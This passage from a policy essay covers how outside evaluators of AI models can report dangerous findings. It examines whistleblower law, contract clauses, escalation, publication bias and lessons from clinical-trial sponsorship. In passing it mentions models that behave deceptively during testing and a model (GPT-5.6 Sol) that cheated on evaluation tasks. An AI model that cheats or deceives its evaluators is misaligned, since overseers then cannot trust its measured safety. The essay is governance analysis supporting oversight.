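A report to an authority can keep the dangerous details among officials. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law and directs the attorney general to consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. A newspaper article about Ruth's finding could lead attackers to the weakness before the developer fixed it, even if the article left out the method.

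Authorities may do nothing, however. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Ruth might do best to go to both a body with legal powers and one that understands the problem. CAISI has that expertise. SB 53 doesn't define "federal authority", but CAISI probably qualifies because it is part of a federal agency.

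The law gives much less protection to people who go to the press. SB 53 doesn't include the public in its list of recipients, although Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes it as protecting employees who "warn the public". The federal bill covers reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers. Under the EU directive, Ruth could go public if she had reported to an authority and it had taken no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She could do so at once if she had reasonable grounds to believe the danger to the public was imminent or obvious, or an authority was unlikely to deal with it. If a model that would give anyone advice on weapons were due to launch in a week, she might well meet that test.

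In the United States, Ruth should assume that she could lose her job and be sued for talking to a journalist. The new Illinois sentence may eventually change the advice about her job.

### Writing the right to report into the contract

Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts for embedded assessments preserve evaluators' whistleblowing rights, exempt whistleblowing reports from confidentiality, and protect evaluators from retaliation. The protection should cover retaliation by the evaluators' own organisation as well as by the developer, which matters to Ruth because her director wants her to keep quiet.

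Preserving existing rights would do little for her, since she has so few. A clause stating that "nothing in this agreement limits rights under whistleblower law" sounds generous but adds almost nothing for a person whom those laws barely cover. The contract has to create the right itself. For example:

*"The evaluator and its staff may report what they reasonably believe to be a serious danger to the public, in confidence, to any government body named in the annex, whether or not the danger involves a breach of law. The developer will not sue over such a report, or reduce or end access because of it. Staff may enforce this clause themselves."*

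This clause covers dangers that break no law, and it protects the nonprofit as well as Ruth. Ruth didn't sign the contract, so without the clause's last sentence she might be unable to rely on it. The promise about access lasts only as long as the agreement. No clause can make a developer sign a new agreement, but the nonprofit can ask for the right to announce when its access ended, so that others can notice if this happened soon after a report. The nonprofit should also promise its staff in writing that it won't punish them for using the clause.

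Developers have reasonable objections to whistleblower protections. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the protections could expose developers to more liability, and that it is hard to settle which information or events an evaluator may report. It helps to list who may receive a report and to limit the detail to what they need to understand the danger. A developer may also want notice before an evaluator reports, so that it can ask the authority to protect its secrets. A day's notice is fair, but a right to review the report first could delay the warning until after the launch or discourage the evaluator from giving it.

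### Escalating inside the company first

Ruth should usually warn the developer first, because it can fix the fault fastest. Anthropic took less than a day to fix the monitoring bug that METR found. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had refused to fix it. Without such a procedure, a developer can agree to an assessment more easily, but the evaluator has no agreed next step if the company ignores a warning.

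Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with a named senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This takes the concern away from the team whose work is under review and makes one person answerable for the response. That person may still want to play down bad news, or may lack the authority to impose an expensive remedy. In Ruth's case, the remedy could be postponing a launch the whole company has been preparing for.

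If the developer's response is inadequate, the evaluator could go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This works only if the body is independent of management and can compel it to act. The evaluator and developer also have to agree on how serious a problem must be before the evaluator escalates it. An evaluator whose assessment has ended may not find out until its next visit that the developer never fixed the fault.

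As a last resort, the evaluator would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The contract would define the threshold for doing so, the recipient and anything the evaluator must still leave out. Officials may be able to investigate or order changes when the company's own governance has failed. The objection is that this adds to developers' legal and reputational risks, and a developer worried about those risks can refuse an assessment while assessments are voluntary. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend that escalation at first go no further than the board, and would add government escalation as embedded assessments mature.

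That compromise may help to get assessments started, but it would leave Ruth with no further recourse if the board approved the launch. The contract should at least keep her personal right to report separate from the formal procedure, so that she doesn't have to complete the procedure first. It should also set deadlines that suit the danger. If the launch is a week away, for example, the named employee might have one working day to respond and the board two.

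SB 53 already requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees. The developer must give whoever files a report monthly updates, and must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A contract could open this channel to evaluators with little extra work. Ruth might not stay anonymous, though, since only a handful of people would know what she knows.

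### Ruth's position under each law

The table covers a case in which the nonprofit also has staff in New York and Illinois and Ruth wants to report both the danger and the developer's false statement.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Does it protect Ruth? | What she could report, and to whom | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably not, because "covered employee" seems to mean the developer's own staff | Violations of the act or catastrophic dangers, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people at work | Retaliation and silencing contracts by the developer |
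| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Yes, against the nonprofit | Violations of law, to a government agency or a manager | Retaliation by her employer |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with Article 87 of the AI Act | In force; Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026 | Yes, if an EU country's law applies to her | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act, to an authority, or to the press under strict conditions | Dismissal, liability under the NDA, blacklisting and cancelled contracts, including punishment of the nonprofit |
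| Defend Trade Secrets Act | In force | Yes | Suspected violations of law, in confidence, to an official or a lawyer | Trade secret claims against her |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force | Only if the developer may have broken securities law | Possible securities violations, to the SEC | Using the NDA to stop her |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, still in committee in July 2026 | Not yet; it would protect her against the nonprofit | Violations of federal law or neglected dangers, to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager | Retaliation by whoever pays her |
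| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | In force | Probably not for a report about the developer | Violations or dangers in her employer's practices, to a manager or a public body | Retaliation by her employer |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act, section 20 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason as in California | Violations of the act or catastrophic dangers, to state or federal authorities or certain people at work | Retaliation and silencing contracts by the developer |
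| New sentence in the Illinois Whistleblower Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Probably, against the nonprofit | Violations of the AI act; the sentence names no recipient | Retaliation by her employer |

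## Accounting for findings that never appear

If Ruth stays silent, the public will hear only the developer's claim that outside testers found its safeguards to be sound, which will mislead people about that model. If unfavourable findings go missing more often than favourable ones, even someone who reads every published evaluation will think AI models are safer than the evaluators found them to be, a distortion researchers call publication bias. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result.

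### How missing reports distort the record

Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations and reach an unfavourable conclusion in 30 of them. They publish 90 per cent of the favourable evaluations but only 50 per cent of the unfavourable ones.

| | Completed | Published | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 70 | 63 | 7 |
| Unfavourable | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 22 |
| Share unfavourable | 30% | 19% | 68% |

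Even if all 78 reports are accurate, someone who reads them will find that about 19 per cent are unfavourable, when the true share is 30 per cent. A larger sample wouldn't help, because 1,000 evaluations with the same publication rates would also produce a record that is about 19 per cent unfavourable.

The size of the bias depends on the ratio between the publication rates for unfavourable and favourable evaluations. If evaluators published half of all their reports regardless of the result, about 30 per cent of the published reports would still be unfavourable. A reader who knew the ratio could calculate the true share, but outsiders normally don't know it. The same 78 reports would be consistent with a true share of 49 per cent if unfavourable evaluations were a quarter as likely as favourable ones to be published.

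Knowing how many evaluations took place helps, even without the ratio. Suppose there were 100 evaluations and 78 reports, 15 of them unfavourable. The true share of unfavourable results is then between 15 per cent, if all 22 missing results are favourable, and 37 per cent, if none are. The public has no such count for AI evaluations.

### Where findings drop out

Many evaluations never begin, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A developer can refuse access for reasons unrelated to the likely result, such as security or a lack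 of time. One refusal does not necessarily end the relationship either, since the institute published results on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in December.

Developers can also choose when to invite an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that if reviews happen only when a developer wants them, it may ask for them when it expects good results. A company might, for example, wait to invite evaluators until it has rebuilt its monitoring system. METR's March 2026 assessment of Anthropic's monitoring was a one-off of this kind, with a follow-up only tentatively planned. It still found serious weaknesses, so choosing the timing doesn't guarantee a favorable report.

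Sometimes findings never appear because the evaluator declined to do the evaluation. SecureBio reserves the right to refuse if there is too little protection against harmful use of its tests, and the ARC Prize Foundation refused to test Claude Fable 5 under Anthropic's data-retention terms. An evaluator that turns down bad terms protects its own credibility, but the developer can then hire a less demanding one, whose report may be the only one readers see.

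Other engagements end before the evaluator has finished. This can hide unfavourable findings even when everyone acts in good faith, because a surprising result takes longer to confirm than an expected one. If a model behaves deceptively two days before access ends, a careful evaluator will want to rule out a fault in its own software and run the test again. An evaluator that runs out of time may leave the result out or mention it only as a possibility. Charnock and colleagues note that a hard deadline may discourage evaluators from pursuing such leads at all.

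A developer with a right of approval or an exit clause may prevent a completed report from being published. Governments can block reports too. The Trump administration reportedly told the US testing centre CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). If the order stands, the public may not learn the results of CAISI's later evaluations, even if the developers would have allowed publication.

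Evaluators also leave things out themselves. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that every new project starts at the highest level of secrecy, and that anyone who wants to share more must make the case for it. This rule is sensible for dangerous research, but it can keep more unfavourable findings than favourable ones from being published. An evaluator can safely publish nearly everything about a test showing that a model can't help anyone make a weapon, but has to withhold some of the evidence, and perhaps the finding itself, if the model can help.

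Finally, a finding may appear only as a line or two in a system card. If the card mentions outside testing without specifying it, as xAI's did, readers cannot ask the tester whether the summary is fair.

Small losses at each of these points add up. If an unfavourable finding is 90 per cent as likely as a favourable one to survive each of six stages, it is only 53 per cent as likely to survive all six, slightly worse than the ratio in the example above. The record could therefore become badly distorted even if no one suppresses a report.

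### Why an evaluator might soften a finding

An evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to tone down its criticism. A simple repeated game shows when that reason is strong enough to matter.

Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding and can either report it plainly or soften it. Plain reporting improves its reputation by an amount *R*, but adds *p* to the probability that the developer will never work with it again. Each future engagement is worth *V* to the evaluator, in income, data and standing. After each engagement, there is a probability *d* that another would normally follow. Future access is then worth *dV* + *d*²*V* + *d*³*V* and so on, which adds up to *dV*/(1 − *d*). The evaluator does better by being candid if

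*R* > *p* × *dV*/(1 − *d*).

If *V* is 1 and *d* is 0.8, future access is worth 4. If candour adds 50 percentage points to the risk of losing that access, the expected loss is 2. An evaluator who would gain only 1 in reputation from candour therefore does better to soften the finding. Candour would be the better choice only if it added less than 25 percentage points to the risk.

If developers keep inviting lenient evaluators and stop inviting harsh ones, the lenient ones will write most of the reports, even if they all believe what they write and never consider whether a harsh report would lose them future invitations.

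Some testimony indicates that evaluators feel this pressure. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that insiders told its author they could not publicly criticise AI companies without losing access to their models. The essay doesn't name the insiders or describe a case in which an evaluator lost access. The essay also objects that many senior evaluators used to work at AI companies. One respondent defended this practice because expertise is rare and financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason, but accepted that the fear of losing access was a much better criticism.

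METR's experience suggests that the risk is smaller for a well-known evaluator. After METR published the flaws in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic let it test Claude Opus 5.5 and assess the company's research. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor less than five months after METR reported how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. Many people would notice if a developer dropped METR after a critical report, and that could hurt the developer's reputation. A favourable report is also worth more to a developer if it comes from an evaluator known to criticise. A small or new evaluator has much less of this protection.

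Three changes could make candour the better choice:

- **Several evaluators test the same model.** An evaluator that softens a finding then risks having another one publish it. If the chance of that is 50 per cent and the embarrassment would cost the evaluator 3, softening has an expected cost of 1.5. Candour is now worth 2.5 in total, more than the 2 it costs. But this works only if the evaluators look for the same problems and can publish. If the developer needs only one evaluator and can choose among many, competition makes a critic easier to replace.
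- **The law requires access.** This lowers *p*, but only if the developer can't choose a different evaluator next time. Under the Illinois audit requirement, developers will hire the auditors themselves, so a harsh auditor could still lose a client.
- **Someone other than the developer pays.** The evaluator then loses no income when it loses access, which lowers *V*. It still loses the chance to study new models, and for an organisation that exists to study them, that may matter more than the money.

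### Who pays for evaluations

Evaluators disagree about whether to take developers' money. METR refuses it and relies mainly on donors, including the UK's AI Security Institute. But according to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it uses the free access it gets from AI companies for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR would therefore lose something by breaking with a developer, even though developers don't pay it.

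Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations. It argues that evaluation should become an established industry in which assessors earn a living from their work. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome and takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and charges nothing for other engagements.

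OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and the payment never depends on their results. This rules out paying for favorable findings, but an evaluator may still worry about getting the next contract. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron while earning millions in consulting fees from it. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client.

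Koivula and Tlaie call donations unpredictable and too small to support enough evaluators. Donors may also prefer certain results. Someone who donates because they fear AI may be more impressed by alarming reports, which would bias the record in the opposite direction. An evaluator should therefore disclose its main donors as well as any payments from developers.

### What the published record shows

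Many unfavourable findings do reach the public. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and evaluation organisations. It classed 211 of the reports' 1,120 distinct findings as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard. Developers also publish unfavourable findings themselves, as Anthropic did with Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4.

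The adverse findings make up 19 per cent of the total, which is by coincidence the same share as in the invented example. The example counts whole evaluations, whereas the study counts individual findings and defines "adverse" narrowly. The study covers only published reports, so it can't show what share of all findings, published or not, were adverse.

The study's other main result is that, for 154 of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly linked any specific and proportionate response to the finding. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it. But if a developer can publicly ignore an unfavourable finding without much harm to itself, it has less reason to suppress one. Developers may also have let these findings appear because they expected little trouble from them, and blocked others that would have been harder to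 ignore.

Some evidence does point towards bias. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting was weak in areas where negative findings could damage their reputation or attract regulators. That finding doesn't cover outside evaluators' reporting, but the same companies write the system card summaries through which the public learns about many outside tests. The study also found that outside evaluators concentrate on prominent commercial models and leave whole categories of others under-examined. A lack of negative findings about an obscure model may therefore mean only that nobody has tested it.

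No study appears to have measured the bias that unpublished findings cause in AI evaluation. A researcher would need a list of evaluations that includes the unpublished ones, along with their results. Researchers could measure this bias in antidepressant trials because an American regulator held records of trials that were never published in journals, but no outsider has such records for AI.

METR's public list of evaluations includes no report on an xAI model, although METR says that xAI has given it access and free use of its models. METR may have used the models only for research, in which case no report is missing, or it may have carried out an evaluation that it could not or did not publish. Readers can't tell which from the list because it includes only published reports.

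Researchers could get some evidence of unpublished findings by comparing reports that needed a developer's approval with reports that did not. If the first group contained far fewer adverse findings, that would be a reason for suspicion but not proof, because contracted evaluators often ask different questions and test different versions of a model.

### Registers and public statements

A public register of engagements would supply the missing count. Before testing begins, the evaluator would record the developer, the model version, the questions it plans to answer, the expected dates, the publication terms and any payment. Afterwards it would add a link to its report or explain why there isn't one. Listing the questions would let readers see whether the report leaves any of them out.

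Developers would object that an entry could reveal an unreleased model. A neutral organisation could therefore keep each entry sealed until the model is released or six months have passed, whichever comes first. Some models are never released, and without the six-month limit their entries would stay sealed forever.

A voluntary register would have gaps, since the developers with the most to hide could stay out of it. It would also miss evaluations that never began, unless evaluators recorded the requests for access that developers refused. Some of those refusals may be reasonable, for example when the evaluator lacks the security or expertise to handle the model.

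Freedom of information law is a poor substitute for a register. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued, the Trump administration agreed in September to produce documents about its voluntary AI testing framework but then withheld key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Private evaluators and developers are generally not subject to freedom of information requests.

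Until a register exists, an evaluator can publish a short statement whenever it completes an engagement. The wording can keep readers from assuming that the developer passed:

*"We tested this model from 3 to 14 May. We have not published our findings because the developer withheld its approval. This statement does not mean that the results were favourable."*

The contract has to let the evaluator issue such a statement and give the reason for not publishing. The evaluator should also issue one after every engagement, because if it did so only when a developer blocked a report, developers would treat the statement as an accusation and refuse to allow it.

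### Taking choices away from the developer

Regular reviews would stop developers from choosing a flattering time for them. Charnock and colleagues discuss reviews at fixed intervals, reviews after a serious incident or a large increase in a model's abilities, and unannounced visits. But a company can prepare for a date it knows, it may be the only one that knows an incident has happened, and unannounced visits are expensive to arrange. Even so, quarterly reviews combined with reviews after incidents would leave a developer much less choice than it has when it decides each time whether to be reviewed.

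With pooled funding, an evaluator's income would not come directly from the developer it tests. Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each pay 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, which they compare to what large American companies pay their auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

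Who chooses the evaluators matters more than pooling the money. If the companies paid into a fund but still chose their own evaluators, the evaluators would have the same reason to please them as before. A fund that chose the evaluators still could not guarantee them access to an unreleased model, so the companies would have to agree in advance to admit whomever it selected. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That is practical, but because the Forum represents developers, the fund's rules should keep it from influencing who gets the work.

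Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period, as the United Kingdom requires for the auditors of listed companies. An evaluator that knows an engagement with a developer is its last has no future access to lose, so it has less reason to soften its report. Its successor may also discover anything it left out.

The drawback of rotation is that each new team has to learn the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest that where rotation isn't feasible, the evaluators' coworkers who don't work inside the developer should periodically review the findings. Where it is feasible, the contract should set the rotation date before testing begins, so that the developer can't use rotation to get rid of a critic.

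## Learning from sponsors' control of clinical trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and universities and hospitals carry them out. The company, called the sponsor, hopes for a favourable result, while the investigators who run the trial want to publish what they find, and the two sides have fought over publication for decades. Researchers have read hundreds of trial agreements and traced many unpublished results, so medicine has evidence about publication terms that AI evaluation still lacks.

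### Betty Dong and Nancy Olivieri

In 1987 Flint Laboratories, which made the thyroid drug Synthroid, approached Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Dong had already published a letter favouring Synthroid, and both sides expected a trial to show that it was better than its competitors. *Thyroid Storm* (Rennie, 1997), an editorial in the medical journal JAMA, reports that Dong's team gave 22 women four preparations of the same hormone in random order, each for at least six weeks. By the end of 1990 it was clear that all four were equivalent. The team calculated that Americans could save $356 million a year by replacing Synthroid with the others.

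Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed defects, such as omitting steps that the trial's protocol (its written plan) had never required, and it complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. JAMA accepted the paper and scheduled it for 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it twelve days before publication. She had signed a contract in 1988 under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company, and the university would not defend her team if Boots sued.

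Dong had thought the clause was routine. The university's rules forbade such clauses and gave a sponsor at most 30 days to comment, plus 60 if it was applying for a patent, but nobody had checked her contract against them. When she later asked a university lawyer, she learned that such contracts had never prevented publication. Her mistake is easy to repeat. METR also relied on an informal understanding when it let OpenAI approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. Such an understanding can last for years and then fail when the company changes owners or the stakes rise.

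Both happened to Dong. Boots was about to sell its drug business, which the chemical company BASF bought for $1.4 billion in March 1995. That July, company employees published Dong's data without acknowledging her team and reached the opposite conclusion. The company stopped blocking her paper in November 1996, after an investigation by the *Wall Street Journal* and pressure from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). JAMA published *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, by Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997), in April 1997. The delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997).

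Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was testing deferiprone in two trials sponsored by the drug company Apotex. The drug removes the excess iron that builds up in people who need regular transfusions. In early 1996 Olivieri found that it was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disputed this, but the hospital's research ethics board accepted that she had to tell the patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials and threatened legal action if she told patients or anyone else. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, worsening liver damage, and told her patients despite further threats.

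This account comes from an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), which exonerated Olivieri in 2001. The inquiry held that an investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk must tell the participants, even if others disagree. The FDA gave deferiprone accelerated approval in 2011, but whether the drug is useful is a separate question from whether participants should have been told of the suspected risk.

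One of the two trials had a contract that gave Apotex control over the data for a year after the trial ended, which the University of Toronto's policy allowed. The other trial's contract had no confidentiality clause. According to *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2002), both risks emerged from that trial. Apotex threatened Olivieri anyway, and neither the hospital nor the university gave her effective support until 1999. For much of that time, the university was discussing with Apotex what would have been the largest donation in its history. A contract that permits publication is therefore of limited use to someone whose employer won't help defend their right to publish.

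### What trial agreements allow

A trial's protocol often states who may publish the results. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) examined the protocols of 44 Danish trials approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 of them, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 contained other constraints, such as a right to review the draft. None of the published articles mentioned these constraints. According to *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009), the researchers used Danish protocols because they could not get access to British ones.

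The researchers also read 44 protocols from 2004 and found similar terms. The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) reports that the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61 per cent of these protocols, and that 32 per cent had other constraints.

Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, examined a much larger sample of 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of the 456, or 86 per cent, the company could "disapprove or at least review" any publication. The researchers had planned to count vetoes and mere rights of review separately, but they combined the two because the wording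 of many protocols was so ambiguous. The 86 per cent is therefore not the share of trials with a veto.

Their comparison of protocols with published articles is more troubling. Of the 268 published trials whose protocols set out publication terms, 197 had articles that did not mention those terms. In 25 articles the authors implied that they had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained restrictions. Statements about independence in AI evaluation reports could be wrong in the same way, which is a good reason to quote the publication clause itself.

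The study does not show how often companies used their powers. Researchers had published 61 per cent of the trials with restrictions and 72 per cent of the 39 without, but with so few unrestricted trials, chance could easily account for the gap. Investigators rather than companies also ran most of those 39 trials, which may have differed from the restricted trials in other ways.

In a survey of 2,100 life scientists that Rennie discusses, almost a fifth said they had delayed publishing by more than six months. Of the 410 who did, 28 per cent said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. That is about 5 per cent of everyone surveyed, though it is unclear how many of these delays came from sponsors rather than the scientists themselves.

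American medical schools reported much stricter standards than the European protocols would suggest. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiate trial contracts, and 107 of 122 institutions took part, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005). More than 85 per cent said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. But half would let the sponsor write the first draft, 24 per cent would let it insert its own statistical analyses, and 41 per cent would let it bar investigators from sharing data with third parties after the trial. A school could therefore refuse the sponsor a veto and still leave it with much influence over the article.

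Mello's results may differ from the Danish ones partly because the countries differ, but the studies also examined different things. Mello asked what administrators would accept, while Gøtzsche and colleagues read what investigators had agreed to. In 1988, UCSF could truthfully have told Mello that its rules forbade a sponsor's veto over publication, yet Dong signed a contract that included one. An AI evaluator's published principles deserve the same caution, because they may not match the contract for a particular evaluation.

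### What the journals left out

Some of the best evidence of missing results comes from antidepressant trials. Companies seeking approval for a new drug must give the FDA the results of all their mid-stage and late-stage trials, including unpublished ones. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials, which covered 12 drugs and 12,564 patients, with what journals had published.

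| FDA's judgement | Trials | Unpublished | Published as positive | Published as not positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| Total | 74 | 23 | 48 | 3 |

The published articles presented 94 per cent of the trials they covered as positive, but the FDA considered only 51 per cent of all the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*.

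Missing trials account for only half of that difference. The FDA considered 37 of the 51 published trials positive, or 73 per cent, so the missing trials raised the share of positive results from 51 to 73 per cent. Favourable presentation of another 11 trials raised it to 94 per cent. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* describes how, in a larger set of 105 trials, articles made ten negative trials appear positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or replacing the main outcome with a secondary one. Winning the right to publish may likewise solve only half the problem for an AI evaluator if the developer can still choose which result comes first.

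These comparisons don't show who was responsible. A sponsor may have blocked an article, the investigators may have lost interest in a failed drug, or a journal may have rejected the paper.

The broadest evidence is a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. They pooled research comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often, and standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Control over publication is only one possible cause, since a sponsor can also compare its product with a weak drug or fund the trials most likely to succeed. For AI evaluation, the review is a warning that sound methods alone may not remove a sponsor's influence.

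### The reforms and what they achieved

In 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tried to use its members' control over publication to change trial contracts. It issued a joint statement that investigators should have access to the data and be free to publish, and that editors could refuse articles from trials whose sponsors had controlled whether the results were published. This was a serious threat because investigators need journal articles for their careers.

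Researchers at Duke University surveyed 108 medical schools about agreements made between November 2001 and January 2002, and found that few met the editors' standards, according to Relias Media's *Duke: Industry-sponsored studies may be trouble*. The agreements were made only months after the editors' statement, so many schools may not have had time to change their contracts. Most agreements gave investigators the data from their own hospital. But the study's senior author told Duke Health that one hospital rarely enrols enough patients for a statistically significant result. Investigators who saw only their own data therefore could not check the sponsor's conclusion. AI evaluators have the same problem when they see their own test results but not the developer's incident records.

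Restrictions were still common in Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 of these trials. Of the 32 that companies fully sponsored, 29 (91 per cent) restricted publication, the same share as in the Danish protocols of 1994 and 1995. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials, and investigators had to comply with its comments in 13. The study did not count outright vetoes separately, so they may have become rarer. To get the documents, the researchers had to sign confidentiality agreements, which kept them from sharing detailed examples.

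Paludan-Müller and colleagues also found that none of the patient consent documents for the 30 restricted trials mentioned these terms. Similarly, the mathematicians who wrote problems for FrontierMath did not know that OpenAI was paying for the benchmark.

From 2005, leading journals required investigators to register a trial publicly before it began, so that others would know it existed and what main outcome it would measure. KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials* reported that 12 journals had agreed to this requirement. A 2007 US law then required sponsors to post summary results of many trials in a public database by set deadlines or face possible penalties. This duty applies even when a sponsor blocks an article about the trial.

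Compliance has been uneven, and universities as well as companies have failed to report results. *Noncommercial US Funders Policies on Trial Registration* (2019) found that six of nine large non-commercial American funders of health research had a written policy on registration, results and data sharing, and that five or six monitored compliance, depending on the requirement. *Results reporting for clinical trials led by medical universities* found that results from Nordic trials were often missing or late.

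The published record has nevertheless improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the 2008 comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Articles agreed with the FDA's conclusion for 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The published trials still exaggerated the drugs' effect, but half as much as those of the older drugs had.

Turner and colleagues' list of the 30 newer trials suggests that registration helped. Investigators published all 22 trials listed with a registry number, but only two of the eight listed without one. The unregistered trials may have been older, so other changes in practice could explain some of the difference. But publication improved while restrictive contracts remained common, at least in Denmark, so public registration may have helped more than the appeals for better contract terms.

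### How far the comparison holds

The FDA sees unpublished trials because companies need its approval. AI developers in the United States show their models to government testers voluntarily, so their situation is closer to Synthroid's than to the antidepressants'. Thyroid extracts were already on sale when a 1938 law began requiring proof of safety, and the FDA had never set standards for comparing thyroid products, so the company could sell Synthroid without giving the FDA Dong's results. In 1995 it told the agency that it knew of no study that met certain criteria, although Dong's study met them. An AI evaluator could create a partial substitute for the FDA's records by depositing a dated copy of its draft with a neutral organisation before the developer reviews it. Researchers could later compare drafts with published reports, as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews with journal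 articles.

Trials also follow a fixed protocol. This helped Dong because the university could point out that Boots had agreed to the statistical methods it later attacked. An AI evaluator would also benefit from settling its methods before testing. For example, METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating. If an evaluator states in advance which way of counting it will put first, the developer can't push for a more flattering one after seeing the results.

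An AI evaluator can't plan every test in advance. The most important finding may be behaviour that nobody expected, which an evaluator that ran only its planned tests would miss. Evaluators can follow the practice in clinical trials of reporting the planned results first and labelling the rest as exploratory. They should tell the developer about their plan but not ask for approval, because a developer that can veto a test can prevent an unfavourable result without having to suppress it.

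A short delay in publication is reasonable in medicine because a company may lose its patent rights if investigators publish an invention before the company applies for a patent. Once it has applied, publication does little harm, so a delay of sixty days can be enough. A training method that an AI developer keeps as a trade secret loses its value whenever someone publishes it, so the developer has to redact it instead. AI developers therefore have a better case for permanent redactions than drug companies do. A delay can still work for security flaws, because publication becomes much safer once the developer has fixed them.

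Delay also matters more in AI. Dong's finding was still useful in 1997, because patients were taking the same drugs as in 1990. AI models are replaced much faster, so a developer that can delay a report until the next model comes out doesn't need a veto. Even the University of California's limits would be too generous, since 30 days is about four times as long as SecureBio had to test GPT-5.5.

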